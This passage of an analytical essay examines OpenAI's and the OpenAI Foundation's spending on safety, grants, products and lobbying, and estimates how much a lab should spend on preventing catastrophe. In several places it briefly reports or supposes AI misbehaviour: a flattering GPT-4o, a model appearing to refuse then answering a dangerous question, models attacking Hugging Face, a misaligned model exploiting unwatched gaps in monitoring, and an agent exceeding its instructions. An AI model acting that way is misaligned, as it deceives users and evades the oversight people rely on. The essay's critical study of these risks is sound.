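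The Foundation has kept to that plan. By early December it had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026). Approved grants often run for several years, so payments are the better figure to compare with the 5% rule. The payments come to well under 1% of the Foundation's assets.

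It has announced amounts for less than half of the $1 billion:

| Programme | Amount announced in 2026 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Health | more than $225 million | $100 million for a first round focused on Alzheimer's disease; more than $125 million for scientific data |
| AI resilience | more than $130 million, not yet final when announced | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, AI's effects on young people |
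| Community nonprofits | $59.5 million | The last $9.5 million of the first fund and a second fund of $50 million |

The health money supports research that markets tend to neglect. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) argue that some valuable datasets will never exist because no single institution has enough reason to pay for them. One of the grants will fund open data for predicting how the body absorbs and distributes drugs.

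The second community fund went to 163 nonprofits in October. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) mentions a legal aid office in California that is trying out AI for client intake, and a jazz workshop in Nashville that wants to make its concert archive searchable. If the mission is to spread the benefits of AI, these grants and the health grants serve it directly, but they do almost nothing to avert a catastrophe.

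The $25 billion could do much more, but the Foundation has not committed to a pace for giving it away. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025) noted this in December 2025, and the announcements of 2026 refer only to "the years ahead". They also do not divide the sum between health and resilience. Over ten years, the pledge would come to $2.5 billion a year, or 1.5% of the Foundation's assets at the end of 2025. At $1 billion a year it would take 25 years, whereas OpenAI wrote in 2023 that superintelligence could arrive within the decade.

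### AI resilience

Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, runs the resilience programme. According to the newsletter Sources, he moved to the Foundation in March from the company's research side, where he had started the team whose work led to OpenAI's reasoning models.

In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba recalls that the early OpenAI team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment. He still considers alignment critical, but now calls it "only one part of the puzzle". He compares AI with fire and electricity, which became safe enough to live with because societies created fire departments, wiring codes and independent testing laboratories. He argues that the Foundation should pay for similar safeguards for AI, especially where companies will not.

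The comparison suits misuse better than loss of control. A wiring code works because electricity behaves the same way whatever the code requires, while a capable misaligned model might look for gaps in its safeguards. Zaremba does include this danger in one of his four areas, the safety of models themselves, for which he wants independent evaluators, public infrastructure for checking models in use, and more research on alignment.

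The clearest example of a resilience grant is the $17.2 million for biosecurity that went to SecureBio, a nonprofit whose detection team looks for new outbreaks by sequencing the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs. Most tests detect only pathogens chosen in advance, so they could miss a virus engineered to match none of them. Sequencing picks up a wide range of genetic material without a preset list.

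SecureBio now needs fourteen days to get from a sample to a usable result, and it plans to cut this to three. Outbreaks grow exponentially, so if infections doubled every four days, a warning eleven days earlier would come when there were about a seventh as many cases. SecureBio acknowledges that protecting a whole country would take far more money, and one purpose of the grant is to show other funders what a larger system would cost.

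The Foundation has announced much less on model safety, the area closest to OpenAI's own warnings. Its summer and autumn announcements cover health data, farm forecasts, speech technology and help for cities, but include no grant for model safety. In late September its home page still listed Zaremba's essay as the latest news on AI resilience. The Foundation may have made model safety grants without announcing them. OpenAI has announced $7.5 million for independent alignment research, but that money came from the company, not the Foundation. The safety group Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, runs on a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Redwood's funder, Coefficient Giving, has a small fraction of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth.

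The sums are also small compared with the company's budget. Raising OpenAI's safety work from a hypothetical 5% of its research spending to 20% would have cost another $2.9 billion in 2025. The $130 million for resilience would cover less than 5% of that, even if all of it went to model safety. The Foundation could have raised the full $2.9 billion by selling about 2% of its equity.

### Is $1 billion far too little?

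The case for giving faster starts from OpenAI's own expectations. If the company keeps growing without a dramatic breakthrough, its shares will probably gain value faster than the Foundation gives money away, so the Foundation will get richer every year and its grants will not keep up. If OpenAI instead builds AGI within a few years, the Foundation will be far richer still, but money to prepare for AGI will come too late. If the AI boom ends in a crash, the Foundation will lose much of its money before anyone has used it. Large grants now look better than small ones in all three cases.

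The Foundation's wealth is in shares of a private company, and it cannot pay a laboratory's staff with shares. Much of AI safety philanthropy has the same problem, and Stan reports that the next wave of donations depends on two AI companies listing their shares. This justifies a delay of a year or two at most, because investors already buy OpenAI shares privately and the company has filed to go public. To raise $8.35 billion at the value in the tax return, the Foundation would have to sell about 6% of its equity, or roughly 1.5% of the company, and it would still control OpenAI.

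A stronger reply is that it takes time to give money away well. Coefficient Giving says it directed a little over $4 billion in more than a decade up to mid-2025, and that 2025 was the first year it passed $1 billion. The OpenAI Foundation was still hiring its first programme heads in March 2026, so $1 billion in a year is fast. A rushed funder could easily waste money or give a small field more than it can use.

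This explains a slow start in alignment research, which has few experienced people, better than a slow start in other fields. SecureBio's laboratory could already process more than 80 samples a week but had been running well below that because supplies were expensive, a kind of limit that donations can remove. The Foundation could also give money to funders that already have staff and experience. In health, charities that give cash to poor families could use large sums quickly, though such grants would have less to do with AI.

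The last reply is that the shares may be worth far more later. If they gain 50% in a year, a Foundation that waits can give $1.5 billion instead of $1 billion. Waiting is then better unless a dollar next year does less than two-thirds as much good as a dollar today. A dollar may well be nearly as useful for Alzheimer's research next year, but it could become less useful much faster for alignment, because methods have to be ready before developers build the systems that need them. The possible rise in share value is therefore a stronger reason to delay spending on health than on catastrophic risk, yet the Foundation has announced more money for health.

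Early giving would also cost less than it might seem. If the Foundation sold 5% of its remaining shares at the start of each year, it would still have 77% of them after five years, whatever happened to the share price. It would keep most of the gains from a boom, and it would already have put some money to use if the shares collapsed.

On balance, $1 billion was a reasonable target for the Foundation's first year but would be too low for its third. The Foundation could answer most of the criticism by publishing a schedule for its giving, for example to reach 5% a year by 2028, with a separate minimum for catastrophic risk.

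### A funder that lives off the company

The Foundation's wealth depends almost entirely on OpenAI's success. If the company's value rises by 1%, the Foundation's equity gains $1.4 billion, which is more than it planned to give away in the whole year. The warrant increases this dependence because it becomes valuable only if the share price grows enormously. If the Foundation paid for independent tests that led OpenAI to postpone a model, and investors then valued the company 1% lower, the Foundation would lose far more on its shares than it had spent on the tests.

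The Foundation may still make such grants. A catastrophe would ruin the value of its shares too, so it has a financial reason to prevent one. But shareholders can gain from taking risks whose worst harms would fall on everyone else. Selling shares would reduce this conflict of interest as well as raise money, which is another reason to sell sooner.

The Foundation and the company also share people. Taylor chairs both boards, and Altman sits on the Foundation's. Anna Makanju, who leads the Foundation's work with civil society, was an OpenAI vice president. Former insiders know where the dangers are, but they may find it hard to fund critics of their old colleagues. Some appointees have weaker ties to the company. Jacob Trefethen, who leads the health programme, came from Coefficient Giving, a major funder of the effective altruism movement, which has sometimes clashed with OpenAI, as Fortune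 (2026) notes. In September the Foundation added the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to its board. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he is less tied to the business than directors who serve on both.

Some of the Foundation's spending may also flow back to OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation's *Open roles* lists a job managing the relationship with OpenAI's business and securing model access and tokens, the units in which AI companies sell use of their models. OpenAI argues that some alignment research needs frontier models and a great deal of compute, which outsiders find hard to get. Such access might therefore help them more than cash. But if the Foundation pays OpenAI for the tokens, its grant money becomes OpenAI's revenue. The community fund avoids this problem by letting grantees choose any company's tools, or none, although it still encourages them to use AI.

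Grants can also affect the critics who receive them. A separate team at SecureBio evaluates AI models, including OpenAI's, for biological dangers. SecureBio says that the grant can pay only for detection, that the two teams have separate leaders and budgets, and that the terms don't limit what anyone there may publish. In April, while the grant was still pending, its evaluators reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous question and then gave much of the answer anyway. That is good evidence that the money did not silence them. A softening of their criticism over several years would be harder to notice. The risk also predates the grant, since AI companies usually pay for the evaluations of their own models.

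OpenAI might also treat the Foundation's grants as a reason to do less itself. Detecting outbreaks earlier makes releasing a model that can answer detailed questions about viruses somewhat less dangerous, but not safe. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards because SecureBio was monitoring wastewater, part of the benefit of that monitoring would be lost.

Grants are also an expensive way for the Foundation to support safety work inside the company. A dollar in grants costs the Foundation a dollar, while an extra dollar that OpenAI spends on alignment costs it about 26 cents through its stake, with the other shareholders bearing the rest. Because the Foundation controls OpenAI, it would do better to press the company to pay for that work and save its own money for things OpenAI cannot credibly do, such as judging its own models, or would have no reason to do, such as sequencing wastewater.

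## Can selling products be a way of reducing the risk?

In principle, selling products can reduce the risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI has given four reasons for thinking that its own products do. It says that frontier research costs more than donors will pay, that safety researchers need frontier models to study, that gradual release exposes faults while they are still small, and that a careful company at the frontier can influence its rivals and the law. OpenAI also believes that giving people useful AI is itself the mission. These arguments make a decent case for having some successful product, but a much weaker case for any particular one. The race that followed ChatGPT's launch counts against all of them.

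### More money than donors would give

In May 2015, half a year before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was "almost definitely not" possible. He thought it would be good, in that case, for someone other than Google to develop it first. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless", according to *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, which OpenAI (2024) published after he sued. *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024) puts the donations at $137 million in cash, plus a little over $100 million in computing credits and discounts.

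By 2017 the founders thought this was far too little. OpenAI (2024) released their emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. In June 2017 Sutskever explained that a large cluster of chips had once let a laboratory run more experiments, but not larger ones. Researchers could now spread one experiment over hundreds of chips, so the smallest cluster that could compete had grown 10 to 100 times. A month later he wanted to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, and guessed that AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware. Brockman reported in January 2018 that wealthy people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. In December 2018 Musk told them to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it".

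The founders were right that donors could not provide enough money. Microsoft's investment in 2019 was about four times the total cash and credits the nonprofit had raised, and Vanian (2019) wrote in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* that even this was small compared with what the company would need.

But the capital argument sets no upper limit on how much money OpenAI might need. In 2019 OpenAI estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion in total. It spent more than three times that in 2025 alone. In a letter to employees that OpenAI (2025) published in *Evolving OpenAI's structure*, Altman wrote of hundreds of billions of dollars and eventually perhaps trillions. The cost of staying at the frontier depends partly on what rivals spend, and rivals respond to OpenAI. In December 2024 OpenAI took some credit for the "vibrant competition" in AI,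 then cited the hundreds of billions that other companies were investing as a sign of how much it would have to raise. If every laboratory reasons this way, the amount each one thinks it needs will keep rising.

Products also help OpenAI raise capital indirectly, by persuading investors. OpenAI built its first product in 2020 because investors wanted to see that its technology could earn money before AGI. Persuading investors is still the products' main financial role, since they did not pay for any research in 2024 or 2025. The need for capital therefore doesn't justify a product with poor commercial prospects.

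Investors' money can also affect a laboratory's judgement. In September 2017, when OpenAI had no product and no shareholders, Brockman and Sutskever admitted to Musk and Altman that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years "drive our decisions". They had nearly agreed to terms that could have given Musk control over AGI, because they thought the shares they would receive were good enough, but they caught the mistake. Raising money also takes up the chief executive's time. In March 2026 Altman handed oversight of safety and security to other executives so that he could concentrate on raising capital and securing compute, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The new overseer of safety, the chief research officer Mark Chen, may know the models better than Altman does, but he has less power to overrule a launch.

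### Do safety researchers need a frontier model?

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI wrote that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, and called it a "false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capability separately. It gave examples in a later statement on safety and alignment: it had found that criticisms written by AI help people notice flaws in a model's answers, and it had used the reasoning of its o1 model to improve that model's alignment. Neither would work with a model that reasons badly. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) go further, arguing that enough progress on alignment will require AI researchers working alongside human ones. They think AI may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028.

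I think this is OpenAI's best argument for building frontier models, since some faults simply don't exist in weak ones.

 

Nobody could have studied the Hugging Face break-in on a weaker model, because a weaker model could not have carried it out. But a laboratory can have a frontier model without selling it, and the models in that attack were unreleased.

The history of training from human feedback supports both sides. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in 2017, three years before OpenAI had anything to sell. OpenAI's first product later helped make the method useful. When Ouyang and colleagues applied it to GPT-3, they trained largely on requests that customers had typed into that product.

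Outsiders can also do good work on models they did not build. Ren and colleagues tested dozens of models for their study of safetywashing, and METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities that OpenAI's own staff had missed. But outsiders depend on developers to sell or grant them access, and they can't try a new method while a large model is training. If every cautious researcher avoided the frontier, all of them would need permission from less cautious companies. That was a serious worry in 2015, when Altman saw Google as the company to beat. It is a weaker reason for OpenAI to stay at the frontier now that safety researchers can also work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

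### What does release teach?

OpenAI argues for gradual release because people, governments and institutions need time to adapt, and because mistakes do less harm while models are weak. In the 2023 post, OpenAI said it wanted to avoid a situation in which the world has "one shot to get it right". Two years later, it explained that this argument depends on AGI arriving as one step in a long series of systems, in which "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If AGI arrives as a sudden jump, people learn little from using today's models, and each release mainly adds danger. OpenAI called the release of ChatGPT a Rorschach test because people judged it by whether they already expected gradual progress or a sudden jump.

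OpenAI believes in releasing a long series of models, but it also warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. This is a large concession, because developers can learn about flattery in future models from one that flatters its users now, but they learn much less about a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to misbehave.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and praised plainly bad ideas. Users noticed within days and OpenAI withdrew it. Gradual release worked as intended, since the public found a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed and the company could reverse it quickly. But OpenAI said one cause was that it had started training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the product helped create the fault as well as reveal it. Some expert testers had also felt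 before the launch that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its test scores and a small trial looked good.

Other lessons may have involved far greater harm to users. Gioino reports that several lawsuits against OpenAI and Altman allege wrongful death and assisted suicide. If the allegations are true, an experiment harmed people who had not agreed to take part in it.

A smaller company could learn much of this too. The chance of seeing a fault at least once is

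chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is how often the fault occurs per conversation and n is the number of conversations. For a fault that occurs once in a million conversations, 10,000 test conversations give a 1% chance of seeing it, and 3 million give 95%. A product with 100,000 users who each have one conversation a day reaches 3 million in a month. ChatGPT, with more than a billion weekly users, would produce the same fault at least a thousand times a week. The extra thousand sightings help with diagnosis, but most of the learning comes from the first few. For slow harms, such as emotional dependence, researchers need to follow the same people for months, which doesn't take a billion users either.

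Gradual release also does not have to mean selling to everyone. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes the company's view that it was too cautious with GPT-2. He argues that OpenAI was already practising iterative deployment, because it released GPT-2 in stages. OpenAI said in a 2025 statement that it might limit a risky model to trusted users, or release only the tools that the model has developed.

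### Influence over rivals and laws

OpenAI has some evidence that its position gives it influence. It says its Preparedness Framework helped inspire the safety commitments that 16 AI companies signed at a global summit, although Anthropic had published a similar policy three months before OpenAI's. OpenAI's proposals to government have become more ambitious. *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) sets out its plan for a national safety framework. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the plan an excellent start, though he thought some of its priorities conflicted.

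In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory safety rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), also endorsed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessors and one on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Lehane admitted that the company had not backed some of them before and said it had changed its position because of the recent jump in capabilities. The legislature had already passed all four bills, so the endorsements could still affect whether the governor signed them but could hardly change their text.

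OpenAI has also used its influence against safety regulation. In 2024 it lobbied California's governor to veto SB 1047, a bill that would have required outside audits and incident reports from frontier developers, and he vetoed it. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age Is a Policymercial* points out that OpenAI itself later proposed auditing and incident reporting. A sympathetic explanation is that OpenAI objected to a single state making such rules. But it has since supported state laws in California, New York and Illinois, so either its view of state regulation changed or that was not its main objection. OpenAI still wants a comprehensive federal law to override state laws on the same risks, which would help safety only if the federal law is at least as strict.

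A powerful company's influence reduces the risk only when the company uses it well. An organization can also have influence without selling products. The Center for AI Safety sells no models, yet it wrote the statement on the risk of extinction from AI that Altman and the heads of OpenAI's main rivals signed.

### The race after ChatGPT

In 2019 OpenAI warned that a competitive race would "make it hard to prioritize safety". Brockman had written in the email of January 2018, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." OpenAI then did more than anyone to start such a race. It released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks later, and Anthropic, which had a chatbot in 2022 but had not released it, put Claude on sale in March 2023. Rivals already had much of the technology, but they learned from ChatGPT how many people wanted it.

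OpenAI later came under competitive pressure itself. Altman declared a "Code Red" in December 2025 after Google improved its Gemini models, according to Information Age's *OpenAI shutting down Sora video generator*. He had also attributed the end of the profit caps to the change in competition. He wrote in the 2025 letter that the caps made sense when it seemed that one AGI project might dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

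Whether the race made the world less safe depends on how much time it cost and how much safety work it prompted. Suppose dangerous AI would have arrived T years after a product launch, and the launch brings it forward by d years. To get the same amount of safety work done, researchers have to work faster by

required speed-up = T ÷ (T − d) − 1

If T is five years and the launch shortens it by one, safety work has to go 25% faster to get the same amount done. If the launch shortens it by two, the work has to go 67% faster. Funding and staff for AI safety have very probably grown by more than that since 2022, partly because ChatGPT made the subject hard to ignore, so the launch may even have helped in this respect. But some work can't go faster just because more people do it. Legislatures need years to pass a law and see whether it works, and young researchers need years to gain experience.

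A defender of early release could add that delay is also dangerous, because if developers hold back while chips get cheaper and more plentiful, the eventual jump in capability could be bigger and more sudden. This would be a good argument for a company that released models early and bought few chips, but it doesn't work well for OpenAI, whose contracts for $730 billion of computing power will greatly increase the supply of chips.

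### Is access the mission?

If the mission is to spread the benefits of AI, products need no other justification. Altman called ChatGPT one of the most direct ways of fulfilling the mission that OpenAI could imagine, and he expects the good it does to outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude". OpenAI reports that Digital Green, which advises farmers in Kenya and India, cut the cost of its advice a hundredfold by building on OpenAI's models, and that Rhode Island's largest healthcare provider used GPT-4 to rewrite surgical consent forms in much simpler English. *OpenAI staff grapples with the company’s social media push* reports that some former employees also think the consumer business can, in theory, serve the mission by funding research and distributing the technology.

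This is a good defence of running models cheaply for many people, but a weaker defence of research, OpenAI's largest expense. A company that cared only about access could do a lot of good by making its existing models cheaper, more reliable and easier to use. Training a much more capable model may bring larger benefits later, but it is also the source of the risk of catastrophe.

### Video, advertising and personal agents

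The argument that selling products reduces the risk is weakest for Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI videos. OpenAI launched it in September 2025, the same month Altman warned that a shortage of compute could force a choice between curing cancer and educating children. Axios' *Sora shows tech is still moving fast and breaking things* (2025) noted the contrast. Platformer's *What everyone is saying about Sora* quotes Altman's defence that OpenAI mostly needs capital for "AI that can do science", and that it is nice to make people smile and hopefully earn some money along the way.

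Sora was a strange way to raise capital. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2*, the company's only plan for revenue at launch was to let users pay for extra videos when demand was too high. Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs* reports that Altman soon conceded OpenAI would have to "somehow make money for video generation", because people were making far more videos than expected, many for tiny audiences. Downloads had fallen 45% by January. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the app, and a planned $1 billion investment from Disney fell through. A spokesperson cited growing demand for compute, and CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch* reports that the company said it had to make trade-offs on products with high compute costs.

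OpenAI deserves credit for closing Sora, since the capital argument did eventually rule out a product. But the compute did not go specifically to safety. Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator* reports that Altman said OpenAI needed to concentrate it on "automated researchers and companies". Automated researchers could work on alignment or on making models more capable.

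There is a better case for advertising, though a narrow one. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promised that ads would support the mission by making AI more accessible, would not influence ChatGPT's answers, and would not lead the company to optimize for time spent. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026), Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, said that the mission is to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay". Annualized ad revenue was $1 billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). It was $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after a Cyber Monday spike, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

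The $2 billion from ads is about 2% of OpenAI's total costs at the third quarter's rate, so ads do little to support the capital argument so far. They do more for access, since the same sum would have covered about a quarter of the cost of delivering all of OpenAI's products in 2025. Researchers learn almost nothing from ads about controlling advanced AI, and ads may make one problem worse. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how users could trust a model trained to bring in advertising revenue. OpenAI's promises rule out such training for now, but a company that sells ads earns more when people come back more often, and the flattering model of 2025 came partly from training on what users liked. When it launched Sora, OpenAI wrote that many apps' problems come from business models that reward decisions "at odds with user wellbeing".

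Personal agents, which carry out tasks for a user instead of only answering questions, are the hardest case. OpenAI wants to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI", and Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) describes its hiring of Peter Steinberger, creator of the agent OpenClaw, that February as a turn towards agents. Businesses may pay well for agents. The safety lessons are also relevant, because an agent that exceeds its instructions while booking a flight is a small version of the failure OpenAI's leaders fear. But agents are useful because they act without constant supervision, so each mistake can do more damage than a bad answer. That is a reason to start with a few thousand users and reversible tasks.

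Agents may also work against OpenAI's aim of spreading power. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, Altman predicted that most people will want one AI service that is useful across their whole lives. If that service is OpenAI's, billions of people could have capable assistants, but one company would decide how those assistants behave.

### A defence that fits any expenditure

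Together, OpenAI's arguments can justify almost anything it might sell. If a product makes money, it pays for research. If it loses money but people like it, it spreads the benefits of AI. If it causes harm, OpenAI has learned something while the stakes are low. If OpenAI withdraws it, the company has shown restraint. Taylor wrote that the company's new structure ensures that its mission and commercial success "advance together", which leaves little room for a product that helps one and hurts the other. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* makes a similar complaint, describing the principles of 2026 as doubling as a justification for business decisions.

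The Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares OpenAI's 2023 plan to an imaginary statement in which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The comparison was fair in 2023, when OpenAI's promises of caution were nearly all about the future, but the pauses of 2026 make it somewhat less fair.

These arguments may still be true, but OpenAI should say beforehand which of them a product is meant to satisfy and what result would show that it had failed. Altman did this once, in *Sora 2*, where he wrote that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that their lives were better for using the app, and that OpenAI would otherwise change it or shut it down. OpenAI announced the closure just under six months after the launch, citing focus and compute, so the public never learned whether Sora had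 met that standard.

Similar tests are possible for the other arguments:

| Argument | What would count against it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | OpenAI keeps products that use more compute than their revenue or appeal to investors can justify, or revenue grows and safety work does not | It closed Sora; it publishes no figure for safety |
| Frontier models for safety research | Its safety researchers can't get enough time on its best models | The Superalignment team reportedly could not; safety research had priority after the first pause in 2026 |
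| Gradual release | Users suffer from faults that testers had already noticed, or the next model arrives before anyone has understood the last | Testers had doubts about the flattering model |
| Influence | Rivals copy OpenAI's pace but not its safeguards, or OpenAI opposes rules like those it proposes | It opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and backed stricter rules in 2026 |
| Access | Most of the gains, or control over the assistants people rely on, end up with one company | More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, many of them free |

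OpenAI named two further tests in 2023. It wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must increase, and that it would significantly change its plans for continuous release if releases began "accelerating an unsafe race". It has never published the ratio or explained how it would recognize such a race. By June 2026 Altman and Pachocki were writing that the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard to escape", and they wanted an international body that could slow frontier development. That comes close to admitting that the unsafe race has begun, and OpenAI released Astra three months later.

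## How much should a lab that fears catastrophe spend on preventing it?

Anyone who says OpenAI spends too little on safety needs some idea of what would be enough. The best-known standard comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), published in *Science* in 2024. In it, the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, with 23 co-authors, called on large technology companies and public funders to give at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. For OpenAI in 2025, that would have been about $6.3 billion.

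### Why a third?

The article's only reason for the size of the fraction is that it would be "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". But if a third goes to safety and the rest to capability research, capability research still gets twice as much. A note to the same sentence cites a 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine learning safety. Such a list can show that much work remains, but not that the work would cost a third of anyone's budget.

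The article makes a better case for a large increase in safety spending than for a third in particular. Bengio and colleagues estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. They argue that many safety problems need dedicated research because training bigger models will not solve them, and that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. These points would support 10% or 50% about as well as they support a third.

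One advantage of setting safety spending as a share of the research budget is that the spending grows as the company builds more capable models. However, OpenAI could reach a one-third share in very different ways. The table assumes that safety took 5% of its research budget in 2025, the hypothetical middle case used earlier.

| How OpenAI reaches a third | Safety | Capability research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
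| Starting point (5%) | $0.95bn | $18.05bn | $19.0bn |
| Moves money from capability research to safety | $6.3bn | $12.7bn | $19.0bn |
| Adds new money for safety | $9.0bn | $18.05bn | $27.1bn |
| Cuts capability research and leaves safety alone | $0.95bn | $1.9bn | $2.9bn |

The last option would fund no extra safety experiments, but it would slow OpenAI's models the most and so might reduce the danger from them the most. The one-third rule treats all three options as equally good.

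The rule also covers a wide range of work. Besides alignment and tests for dangerous abilities, Bengio and colleagues include methods for reducing bias and tools for detecting influence campaigns. Their list is closer to the broad definition of safety work than to the narrow one, so OpenAI could spend a third of its budget this way and still do little about the risk of extinction.

### What would the next dollar achieve?

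Economists would usually ask what the next dollar would achieve, and whether it would do more good somewhere else. Suppose an extra $1 billion for safety lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one in ten thousand. With 8 billion people alive,

8 billion × 0.0001 = 800,000 expected lives

$1 billion ÷ 800,000 = $1,250 per life

"Expected" means an average over everything that might happen. The money would almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives, but it has a one in ten thousand chance of saving everyone. The calculation leaves out future generations, and including them would make the spending look even better.

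A price of $1,250 per life is extremely low, since US policymakers value a life at around $10 million. By that standard, $1 billion is worth spending if it saves 100 lives in expectation, which requires lowering the risk of extinction by only one in 80 million.

But the 0.01-percentage-point effect is an assumption that nobody has measured, and the price per life depends on it. If the true effect were a thousand times smaller, each life would cost $1.25 million. That would still pass the American test, but a donor who could save a life for $5,000 through a health charity should give to the charity instead.

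The effect also depends on how much the lab already spends, because a sensible lab funds its best projects first. Suppose each further billion achieved only a tenth as much as the one before:

| Extra spending | Cut in extinction risk, in percentage points | Expected lives | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| First billion | 0.01 | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| Second billion | 0.001 | 80,000 | $12,500 |
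| Third billion | 0.0001 | 8,000 | $125,000 |
| Fourth billion | 0.00001 | 800 | $1.25 million |
| Fifth billion | 0.000001 | 80 | $12.5 million |

If the lab's limit is $10 million per life saved, it should stop after the fourth billion. The average cost over all five would be only about $5,600 per life, which would hide the fact that the fifth billion exceeded the limit. If returns fell more slowly, with each billion achieving half as much as the one before, the same limit would justify an extra $13 billion, about two-thirds of OpenAI's 2025 research budget. How much the lab should spend therefore depends more on how quickly returns fall than on how much the first billion achieves.

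If researchers are scarce, the returns on extra safety spending could fall almost to zero. Suppose only a few hundred people can do a certain kind of alignment research and all of them already have jobs. OpenAI could use the extra money to raise their pay or hire them away from Anthropic. Its safety budget and staff would grow, but the world would get hardly any more safety research. Money can also train new researchers, but that takes years, which OpenAI may not have if its own forecasts are right. The company hopes that AI will soon do much of the research, which would ease the shortage and make compute more valuable.

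Some safety spending may have rising returns at first. A monitor that watches half of what a model does may be much less than half as useful as one that watches everything, since a misaligned model could misbehave in the unwatched half. A lab that stopped at half coverage because the early results looked poor would be making a mistake.

A company that cared only about its shareholders would count very little of the benefit, because nearly all of the 800,000 people are strangers to it. OpenAI can't reason that way, since its Charter says its primary duty is to humanity.

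### What would people pay to avoid the risk?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates how much a whole society should spend. He starts from the $10 million that policymakers put on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than America's annual gross domestic product (GDP) per person. If the danger would arrive at some point in the next twenty years, the sum comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year.

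That 5% is the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk. If the money only halved the risk, the maximum would fall to 2.5%. The best amount may be lower still, because people should stop spending on prevention once another dollar would be worth more to them elsewhere. So Jones modeled the optimal amount, which depends on how large the risk is, how soon it arrives and how well money reduces it. In most of the cases he tried, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified, even when he placed no value on future generations.

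His results vary a lot with the assumptions. Klement, in *preventing the terminator scenario*, an investor's blog post, gives some of the figures for a danger that arrives within ten years:

| Change from Jones's main case | Optimal spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| The risk is half as large | 8.3% |
| Spending removes a fifth of the risk instead of half | 5.9% |
| People also value the lives of future generations | 29.5% |

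Even the lowest of these estimates is far above what any government now spends on AI safety. But all three are based on the assumption that spending reduces the risk substantially. If nobody knows how to make AI safer by spending money, the optimal amount is close to zero, however large the danger.

Jones supports the calculation with a comparison to Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that large, so similar spending could be worthwhile. The comparison shows that a rich country will give up a lot to avoid a danger it believes in, but not that the money would work as well against AI. Staying at home reduced infections, whereas nobody can yet say how much a billion dollars of alignment research reduces the chance of losing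 control of AI.

One percent of American GDP is roughly $300 billion a year, nearly nine times OpenAI's total costs in 2025, so Jones's model is a standard for a country's spending. It gives a good reason to think that society as a whole spends far too little, but it does not determine how much governments and companies should each pay. If the model is even roughly right, the leading labs could not cover the whole amount, and governments would have to pay for much of it.

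### Who should give up the compute?

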